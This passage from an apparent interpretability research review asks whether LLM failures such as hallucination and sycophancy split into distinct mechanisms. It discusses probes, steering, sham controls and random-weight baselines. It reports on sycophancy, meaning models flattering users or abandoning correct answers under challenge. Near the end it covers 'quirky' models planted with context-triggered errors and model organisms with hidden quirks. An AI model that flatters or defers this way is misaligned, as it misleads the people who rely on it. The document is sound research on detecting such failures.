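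After the researchers corrected for the average difference between the two datasets, a probe trained on the personas also worked on these scenarios, with up to 82% accuracy compared with 33% for guessing. This suggests that the representations have something in common, but it could be a topic, because both the personas and the scenarios involve things like upset people or social backlash.

The causal results are much weaker than the probe results. Removing the directions for a motive had less than 7% of the effect of removing the layer's whole output, after correcting for the effect of random directions. Of the 96 attention heads tested, 26 mattered more for warmth than for the other two motives, and none mattered selectively for either of the others. The paper's abstract describes distinct attention circuitry, but its results section describes a largely shared set of heads.

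Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model, did not steer it from one motive to another, and may have separated patterns in the text rather than motives. Their three motives are a useful hypothesis, but the evidence supports at most the claim that the model represents the three cases differently, and possibly only that the prompts differ.

### Agreement and praise are the better-supported split

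The split between agreement and praise has better support than the split between sycophantic and genuine agreement. Only the first split divides sycophancy into subtypes, because genuine agreement is what we want from a model when the user is right.

The behavioural claim that agreement and praise are distinct is secure, since either can occur without the other. The representational claim is also well supported, though mostly for compliments that researchers inserted. Steering in three models partly supports the causal claim. The predictive claim is largely untested because the praise results come from artificial data.

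There is strong evidence that several models represent sycophantic and genuine agreement differently in their later layers. Steering on TruthfulQA gives some evidence that this difference affects the output. But both results could come from general representations of agreement and truth, so they don't establish a mechanism specific to sycophancy.

To find out whether agreement and praise have a common source, researchers would need cases in which a model gives in or flatters without steering or inserted text. They could then ablate components at the end of the user's message and look for ones that affect both behaviors, like the nine shared by P and Q in the earlier example.

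## If a repair fixes only some cases, does that show subtypes?

A repair that fixes only some cases does not by itself show that a failure has subtypes. Suppose a new instruction corrects a model's invented dates but not its invented names. The two errors may have different mechanisms, since a repair that reached a shared mechanism should have helped both. Or the names may be worse cases of the same failure, which a stronger version of the same repair might correct.

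### Mild and severe cases

Suppose a model errs whenever a wrong answer scores higher than the right one, and a repair of strength 1 raises the right answer's score by 1 on every topic. If the wrong answer leads by 0.5 on questions about dates and by 2 on questions about names, this repair fixes every error about dates and none about names. A repair of strength 3 fixes them all.

In practice the leads would vary. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 1 for dates and from 1.5 to 2.5 for names, the results are:

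| Strength of repair | Dates fixed | Names fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

A researcher who tried only strength 1 would report a perfectly selective repair, although the model handles both topics in the same way.

### Two repairs with crossed effects

A second repair makes the argument much stronger. On a single scale of severity, the stronger repair would fix every case that the weaker one does. As with a double dissociation, severity alone therefore can't explain a crossed result like this one:

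| | Dates fixed | Names fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Repair A | 60% | 10% |
| Repair B | 10% | 60% |

One exception is when a model can err in either direction on a scale, as with caution in the earlier example. Each repair should then push the other group further from the right answer, which a researcher can check in the model's scores.

The researcher also has to define the groups before trying the repairs. Suppose A and B each fix a random 30% of 100 errors. On average, 21 errors respond only to A and 21 only to B. If the researcher names these "type A" and "type B", the crossed effect is perfect, because each repair fixed all of one type and none of the other. But on a second run, each repair would fix about 30% of each type. The researcher can catch this mistake by testing the repairs on new cases, sorted by something measured beforehand.

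Matching the groups for severity removes the simplest alternative explanation, that they differ only in severity. The researcher pairs each date with a name that has the same lead, then compares how often the repair works in each group. If the measured lead is noisy, however, the matched names will tend to be cases that looked milder than they are. Checking the match on a second measurement reduces this risk.

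Finally, each repair needs testing across a full range of strengths. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful template, although it studied side effects, not repairs. It steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each, at five strengths that kept the text coherent, and scored every reply on 67 behaviours. The coherence limit matters for repairs too, because if a group of failures never improves within the usable range, the repair may not affect it, or the failures may be too severe to fix at those strengths.

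Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect. A single pattern, roughly elaborate versus terse replies, explained about 64% of the variance in these effects. A repair can therefore look selective because it changes the style of the reply. For example, making a model terser would remove invented details from long biographies but would not correct a one-word wrong answer, even if both errors had the same cause.

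### When one repair fixes everything

Conversely, a repair that works on every case does not show that all the cases share a single mechanism. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question never hallucinates, whatever caused its hallucinations before. Like the late repairs described earlier, this fix acts after any separate mechanisms have operated.

Trying the repair at earlier layers can help test for subtypes. If it fixes both groups at layer 20 but only one at layer 10, the groups may depend on different earlier steps. This is weaker evidence than a crossed result, because later layers can undo a repair made at layer 10.

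### Ignorance and error

The best-known example of this argument concerns hallucinations. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separate errors a model makes because it lacks the answer from errors it makes despite knowing the answer. They argue that a model should consult an outside source or abstain when it lacks the answer, but that a better prompt or a change to its computation may be enough when it knows the answer.

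They asked three models trivia questions and collected six answers to each. If none was right, they classed the error as ignorance. If all six were right, they asked again with a prompt that might mislead the model. One version contained a story about two students, Alice and Bob, who needed only a pass mark, and another included three questions with false answers. With these prompts, the models gave wrong answers to 4% to 24% of the questions they had previously got right, depending on the model, dataset and prompt.

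The repair was an instruction to give factual and precise answers "regardless of any issues in the text". It corrected 9% to 51% of the errors made despite knowledge, but only 0.8% to 3.2% of those made from ignorance.

This gap is large, but it results partly from how the two groups are defined. Returning to the original prompt is a known fix for every error in the first group, because the model answered correctly six times under that prompt. Every error in the second group had already persisted through six attempts. The researchers describe knowledge as a spectrum and tested only its two ends, so we should expect a mild repair to do better at one end even if there is no boundary between them.

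*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 3% to 5% of questions fell between the two ends. This suggests that the models' answers bunch at the ends, although sampling at a low temperature exaggerates the effect by favouring the most likely answer. Even real bunching would not require two mechanisms. If the training data mentioned most facts either very often or hardly at all, a single way of storing facts could leave most of them either firmly stored or missing.

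The same study replaced the prompt with steering, which cannot supply a missing fact. Steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made despite knowing the answer and 5% to 7% of the others. This avoids comparing one prompt with another, but the researchers computed a separate steering vector for each group, so one vector may have been better than the other. Applying the same vector to both groups at several strengths would be a fairer test.

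### Does outside knowledge reverse the pattern?

Neither study tested the other half of the proposal, that outside knowledge is the remedy when a model doesn't know the answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* comes closer to testing it. The paper divides hallucinations into semantic illusions, which can be corrected by rewording the question, and confabulations, which can't, and uses this division to evaluate 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations.

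Seven methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, compared with 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that add outside knowledge corrected more of the confabulations, about 20%, but they too corrected semantic illusions more often. Since both kinds of method worked better on semantic illusions, the two failures could differ only in severity.

The paper suggests that these methods may not have supplied the specific fact the model was missing. That is plausible, but even a perfect source would probably not produce a crossed effect, because a model can use an answer it is given whether or not it already knew the fact. Extra training on the missing facts might instead help only with ignorance, if it does little for facts the model already stores.

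The paper also addresses the objection that its results are circular. The methods were given only the original question, and the gap appeared even for methods that do no rewording. This rules out a leak of the labels, but differences in severity could still explain the gap. If one of 30 rewordings is enough to correct an error, the model was probably close to giving the right answer, so other repairs should be more likely to correct it too.

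The labels also depend on how many rewordings a researcher tries. Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly on about 13% of rewordings of a typical semantic illusion. If each rewording had an independent 13% chance of success, ten would all fail 25% of the time, and 30 would all fail less than 2% of the time. More attempts can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse. The paper calls the labels diagnostics rather than intrinsic properties of the model.

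When the researchers added an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know", the share of confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, while the share of semantic illusions barely changed (62% and 64%). The labels guarantee this difference, so although it resembles the missing half of a crossed effect, it isn't evidence of one. A question counts as a semantic illusion if any attempt gives the right answer, even if the model says "I don't know" on all the others, so the instruction could only move questions out of the confabulation group.

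### Cueing and thinking

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) compares two repairs on the same failures. One gives the model the first token of the right answer. The other lets it think before answering, and counts as a success if any of 16 attempts is right. Giving the first token fixed about 60% of the failures that thinking fixed, but only 27% to 34% of the rest.

From the published percentages, we can estimate how the failures divide:

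| Rescued by | Model with 8 billion parameters | Model with 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 35% | 28% |
| Thinking only | 24% | 19% |
| Cue only | 11% | 18% |
| Neither | 30% | 35% |

If the failures differed only in severity, either the "thinking only" or the "cue only" group would be empty. Neither is, so the two repairs do not seem to be weaker and stronger versions of the same thing. Some of this result is due to chance, since thinking involves random sampling. The cue also gives away part of the answer, so a model might complete a name from its first token without having stored the fact.

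Thinking and cueing tend to fix the same failures, which fits the idea that many of these facts are stored but hard to retrieve. It would also fit a scale of difficulty, on which easier failures respond to almost any repair. Calderon and colleagues also found that thinking cut the strongest models' recall failures by more than half, to 11–12% of facts, so whether a fact counts as beyond recall depends on how much help the model gets.

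### Are confident errors a subtype?

Another way to divide hallucinations is by confidence. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, asked three models 4,000 questions each and told them they could say "I don't know". For each question, the researchers took one main answer and five samples. If the main answer was wrong and every sample was either wrong or an abstention, they called the error uncertain when at most two samples repeated it, and confident when at least four did.

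They then steered the models towards "unknown". The table shows the rise in abstentions in percentage points. The last column shows the rise when they steered along a random direction that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Correct answers | Uncertain errors, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
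| Qwen3.5 9B | 30 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The repair is selective, but several results suggest a difference of degree. When Sadeghi and Becker pushed harder along the random direction, uncertain errors again moved far more than confident ones, and they conclude that any push moves uncertain answers. Correct answers resisted about as well as confident errors, so resistance seems to reflect how confident the model is in an answer rather than the kind of error.

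A modest difference in commitment would be enough to produce all three gaps between uncertain and confident errors. Suppose an answer's lead over "I don't know" follows a normal distribution with the same spread in each group. If the average leads differ by 1.1 to 1.5 standard deviations, a single push produces all three gaps. The researchers defined the groups by how often the model repeated its answer, which almost guarantees a difference of this kind.

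Probing the models' internal states did not reveal a further difference either. The probe separated uncertain from confident errors no better than the entropy of the first answer token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. But the probe had been trained to predict whether a right answer was reachable, so a probe trained to distinguish the two kinds of error might do better.

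*HACK* makes a stronger case for treating confident errors separately. Models were highly certain in 9% to 43% of the errors they made despite knowing the answer, and these errors recurred across differently worded prompts more often than randomly selected errors did. Methods that abstain when a model is uncertain performed poorly on these errors, but that is almost inevitable. Training an activation-based detector on a set in which 65% of the examples were high-certainty errors improved on existing methods by only 1 to 5 percentage points, so a general detector may miss little about these errors.

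Some confident errors could still form a real subtype. Gemma made confident errors on only 14% of the 4,000 questions, but on 63% of the questions where Qwen did. Training data that repeats a popular misconception could cause this overlap. If so, correcting the stored fact should fix these errors, while after a repair that improves recall, the model would still retrieve the same false answer. Sorting errors by source might therefore produce the crossed effect that sorting by confidence has not.

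### Training on one form and testing on another

If two forms of a failure share one mechanism, training against one should usually reduce the other. Some evidence suggests that detectors transfer between forms of a failure. Simhi and colleagues trained a classifier on errors provoked by false examples and tested it on errors provoked by the Alice and Bob story. At layer 15, it was on average only 5% less accurate than a classifier trained on the story itself. The two prompts may therefore cause errors that look similar inside the model, but a repair may not transfer even when a detector does.

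Vennemeyer and colleagues warn that a model trained to agree less with false beliefs may still flatter its users. Their evidence comes from steering, though, not from training a model against one form of sycophancy and then measuring the other.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes another study that distinguishes deferring to an opinion in the prompt from abandoning a correct answer after a bare challenge, such as "Are you sure?". The study found that the second behavior was largely absent from base models and present after post-training. If training can add one form of sycophancy to a model that already has another, they might be separate failures.

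But severity could also explain this. Suppose a stated opinion reduces the lead of a model's answer over the alternative by 3 units, and a bare challenge reduces it by 1. If the base model's answer starts with a lead of 2, only the opinion changes the answer. If post-training cuts that starting lead to 0.5, both change the answer, even though nothing specific to challenges has changed.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the rate at which a model changes its answer depends both on how far a claim moves the model and on how firmly the model held its answer, and that post-training mostly affects how firmly it held the answer. Comparing questions on which the base and chat models hold their answers equally firmly would help separate the two explanations. The earlier finding that stated opinions and bare challenges engage different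 attention heads is a better reason to suspect two mechanisms.

A direct test would be to train one copy of a model to stop accepting false claims and another to stop flattering, then measure both behaviours in both copies after different amounts of training. If each copy improved mainly on the behaviour it was trained to stop, even after longer training, severity alone would not explain the result.

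### Is a different response to repair enough?

A developer may not care whether two groups of errors differ in kind or degree, because if a cheap instruction fixes only one group, sorting the errors first saves money either way. For this reason, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* recommends trying different wordings before adding outside knowledge. In its audit of 91 hallucination papers, 15% concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, and most of those had not tested whether a different wording, instruction or sampling setting would have been enough.

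This seems right as a reason to sort errors, but differences in kind and differences in degree call for different decisions. If repair A works best on date errors and repair B on name errors, the developer needs both. If the name errors are only more severe, applying A more strongly may fix both groups, with no need to build B. The boundary between the groups would also move whenever the developer changed the repair's strength or the model, so a severity score would be more useful than two labels.

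Sorting helps in practice only if a developer can also recognise the groups before applying a repair. The labels in these hallucination studies depend on knowing the right answer, which a developer doesn't have when a user asks a new question. Simhi and colleagues trained classifiers to use activations alone to distinguish ignorance, error despite knowledge and correct answers. Accuracy in the highest layer was 60% to 70% when the errors came from false examples in the prompt and about 50% for the other prompts, compared with 33% for guessing. With classifiers this unreliable, a developer might do better to try the easier repair on every question, provided it doesn't spoil correct answers.

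## Can a method for finding subtypes be tested where the answer is known?

Researchers can test a method for finding subtypes on failures whose mechanisms they already know. If the failures all have the same mechanism, any subtypes the method reports are false alarms. Researchers can also build models that fail by two separate mechanisms and count how often the method misses the difference. Tests for false alarms are easier to run and have already exposed problems with probes and sparse autoencoders. No published study seems to have tested for misses on planted failure subtypes.

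The false alarm rate and the miss rate both matter, because a method that always reports two subtypes never misses any. Suppose a method raises a false alarm for 20% of failures with one mechanism and misses 20% of those with two. If 20 out of 100 failures have two mechanisms, the method reports subtypes in 16 of them and in 16 of the other 80, so half of its reports are wrong.

### Sham subtypes

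To make sham subtypes, a researcher divides one failure's examples in a way that shouldn't matter, for instance at random. The researcher then repeats the whole analysis, including any choices made along the way, on these groups.

Suppose a researcher has 200 hallucinations and thinks the 100 that survive rewording have a different mechanism from the 100 that don't. The researcher trains a probe at each of 32 layers to tell the groups apart and reports the best AUROC on held-out examples, 0.62. For random groups of this size, the AUROC at any one layer averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so a single layer would reach 0.62 by chance only about once in 1,000 times.

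But the researcher picked the best of 32 layers, so each sham analysis has to do the same. Suppose the best AUROC then averages 0.56 over 1,000 random divisions, and 13 of them reach 0.62. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the standard formula for such a test:

p = (1 + number of shams that match or beat the real result) / (1 + number of shams)

Here p = 14/1,001, or about 0.014. This is still fairly good evidence of a difference, but much weaker than a p of one in 1,000 would be. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applies the same principle to a search through many latents by comparing the highest observed value with the highest values from shuffled data.

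A topic imbalance could also explain the result. Suppose half the questions are about history and half about sport, and history makes up 62% of the errors that survive rewording but 38% of the others. A probe that recognised only the topic would have an AUROC of exactly 0.62. To check for this, the researcher can shuffle the labels within each topic, so that every sham has the same imbalance as the real groups. The results might be:

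| How the shams are made | Average best AUROC | Shams that reach 0.62 | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all labels | 0.56 | 13 of 1,000 | 0.014 |
| Shuffle labels within each topic | 0.61 | 340 of 1,000 | 0.34 |

The groups would still differ, but no more than their topics would lead us to expect.

Another sham divides the failures by topic alone. If the method finds separate mechanisms for failures about history and failures about sport, it may do so for any two topics. But a topic could coincide with a real subtype, so it is safer to divide the model's correct answers by topic too, because any "subtypes" found among those can't be subtypes of the failure.

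Shams are as useful for interventions as for the probes and angles discussed earlier. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) erased a direction meant to represent a cue in the prompt, then erased one computed in the same way from shuffled labels. The two edits were similar in size. In Llama 3.2 3B, erasing the shuffled direction produced 61% to 76% of the effect of erasing the cue direction. Without this control, most of the effect would have looked specific to the cue.

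### Control tasks

A flexible probe can learn a property by memorising its training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which word has which. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

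| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with a hidden layer could have done this mostly by memorising words. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0).

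For failure subtypes, the control task could assign a random label to each topic or prompt template. If a probe learns these labels as well as it learns the proposed subtypes, it may only be recognising the topics or templates. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will rescue its direct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. Probes trained on the real labels beat the second control by an average of 0.28 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, so they had learned more than position.

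*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on a control task comes from the probe alone. Its method, which prompts a model instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74% on random tags, although other tests had suggested that the method learned little by itself. The activations may have made each word easy to identify. Whether the accuracy comes from the probe or the activations matters less for subtypes, because topic could explain the separation in either case if topic labels are easy to learn.

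### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability researchers should check their methods on a network with random weights, the equivalent of the dead salmon.

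Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran such a test on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model then described what each latent responded to, and they scored how well the description predicted where the latent fired. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. When they replaced each token's vector with fresh noise, the scores fell almost to chance.

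A random network has no mechanism for hallucination or sycophancy, but the text it receives still has structure. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may largely preserve this structure. Latents in random models tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens, while those in trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. An SAE could therefore produce a latent for years or surnames from a network that had learned nothing, so readable labels such as "invented dates" and "invented names" are weak evidence of subtypes.

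Since a random network doesn't produce meaningful failures, a researcher has to give it the trained model's questions and replies and keep the same subtype labels. If the same two groups appear, the text alone is enough to separate them. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. But no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of 100 random versions of the network.

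This test can't rule out a real subtype. In another experiment in the same paper, only the middle layers beat random networks at identifying parts of speech. According to the paper, the other layers may still contain this information, because much of it is already available from the tokens. Similarly, two failures could differ in both wording and mechanism.

### Transformers with known circuits

To measure what a method misses, researchers need models whose mechanisms they know. One option is Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. The compiled model computes exactly what the program specifies, but it is very different from a trained model because most of its weights and activations are zero and it never stores several features in overlapping directions.

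In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic models to follow the same programs. They chose which parts of each transformer should carry out each step. During training, they swapped activations between two inputs in both the program and the transformer, and penalised the transformer if its output didn't change in the same way. They also swapped activations in the unused parts and penalised any change in the output. The collection has 86 models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the name-completion circuit found in GPT-2.

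They used 16 of these models to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep. An earlier comparison, based largely on circuits that people had found by hand, had not found a clear difference between the two. In the models, components outside the intended circuit had an effect under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. Either the circuits aren't entirely as intended, or zero ablation makes irrelevant components look important.

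Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need a different test, because these small models contain too few features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from known features, some of which are correlated or form hierarchies. It found that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning the true features. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for several interpretability methods, also casts doubt on whether SAEs are useful for finding known causal variables.

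The measures used to judge SAEs can be wrong too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests these measures on three deliberately damaged SAEs and on a perfect one that returns the true features. A measure of subtypes should pass the same kind of test by scoring random groups low and groups with different mechanisms high.

### Has anyone planted subtypes?

The closest fine-tuned models are "quirky" models, which answer truthfully in one context and make systematic errors in another. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) looks for these errors by measuring how far a model's probe outputs lie from those on trusted examples. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many such detectors. Some worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. These tests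 measure whether a method can tell an error from normal behaviour, which is probably easier than telling two errors apart by their mechanisms.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a test of subtypes. Its method groups examples by the circuits that explain them, with random groups as a baseline. In three mixtures of different tasks, every group contained examples from only one task. The paper also tested seven pairs of task variants in which the circuit for one variant failed on the other. The method separated the variants in all seven pairs, but different circuits clearly explained different variants in only four, with a weaker pattern in a fifth. So even when a method sorts examples correctly, its circuits may not show why the examples differ. The tasks were also ordinary ones, and nobody knew the true mechanisms the trained model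 used for them.

A direct test would fine-tune some models to fail through one mechanism and others through two, with both groups giving the same wrong answers. But training on wrong answers determines the behaviour but not the mechanism. A model trained to invent dates after one cue and names after another may learn two mechanisms, or it may turn both cues into a single signal to invent something. Training with swapped activations, as in *InterpBench*, could force the model to learn the intended structure. A less demanding option is to train a separate set of components on each failure, then check by ablation that each set affects only its own failure.

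### Many circuits for one network

Even complete access to a small network may not reveal a single mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, they could interpret each circuit as about 536 different arrangements of logic gates. When they instead searched the network for two candidate algorithms, they found perfect matches for both.

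When several circuits can each reproduce a behaviour, a search that returns only one of them could easily create false subtypes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network in which two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit alone reproduces the behaviour. If a search returned A for invented dates and B for invented names, a researcher might report two mechanisms, although both failures use both units. A preference for simple circuits wouldn't help, because A and B are equally simple.

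Intervening on one unit at a time settles this case. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both units remains. The researcher should also check whether the circuit found for dates works on names. If it does, finding different circuits for the two groups is not evidence of subtypes.

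### Does agreement between methods help?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation becomes more trustworthy when it passes several complementary tests. The example with A and B supports this, since an additional test can rule out explanations that fitted perfectly before. But more than one explanation may still remain.

Suppose a researcher adds a second method to the one from the start, which had false-alarm and miss rates of 20%. The second method has the same rates, its mistakes are independent of the first's, and the researcher accepts subtypes only when both methods report them. The false-alarm rate falls to 4%, but the miss rate rises to 36%. Out of 100 failures, both methods would report about 13 of the 20 real cases and 3 false ones, so about 80% of their joint reports would be right, compared with 50% for one method.

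This benefit depends on the two methods being independent. If they share a flawed contrast set, the false-alarm rate could stay near 20%. An ablation on new prompts would be a much better second test than another analysis of the same examples.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that whether methods agree is a separate question from whether any of them finds the truth, and arguably an easier one. Even so, agreement is hard to achieve. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices in circuit analysis and concludes that the evidence does not hold up when those choices change.

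A method can also be checked for consistency with itself. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that the components found for two sets of inputs together should generally be the union of those found for each set separately. If analyzing all hallucinations together revealed a component that was not found when date and name hallucinations were analyzed separately, the division into dates and names would be doubtful. Like the seed comparisons described earlier, this check doesn't require a known answer, but a biased method could pass it every time.

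### From built networks to trained ones

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models are tiny and have only one circuit each, but argue that a method that fails on these models won't work on large language models. This is reasonable, though there may be exceptions. They found that their training procedure left the models with very small gradients, which could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. Those methods might do better on an ordinary model.

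It is also unclear whether large models have more or fewer competing explanations than small ones. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. When they trained a network on several tasks at once, the number fell, at least up to four tasks. Language models are much larger and also perform far more tasks, so we can't tell from these results which effect is stronger in them.

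Planting a behaviour in a real language model avoids the problem of size, but the test's result can then depend on how the behaviour was planted. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models with about a billion parameters each to have a harmless quirk, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Interpretability tools still found the quirk much more easily with some training methods than with others. It was often harder to find when they mixed it into the model's original post-training data than when they added it afterwards, and usually much harder when the model had learned it from another model's replies.

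A miss rate measured on planted subtypes would probably depend on the training method in the same way. If the researcher planted the subtypes by ordinary fine-tuning, the measured rate could be too low, because subtypes that arise naturally may be harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends checking that the model reliably shows the planted behaviour and remains about as capable as the original. For subtypes, it would also make sense to plant the same two routes by several training methods and report the miss rate for each method.
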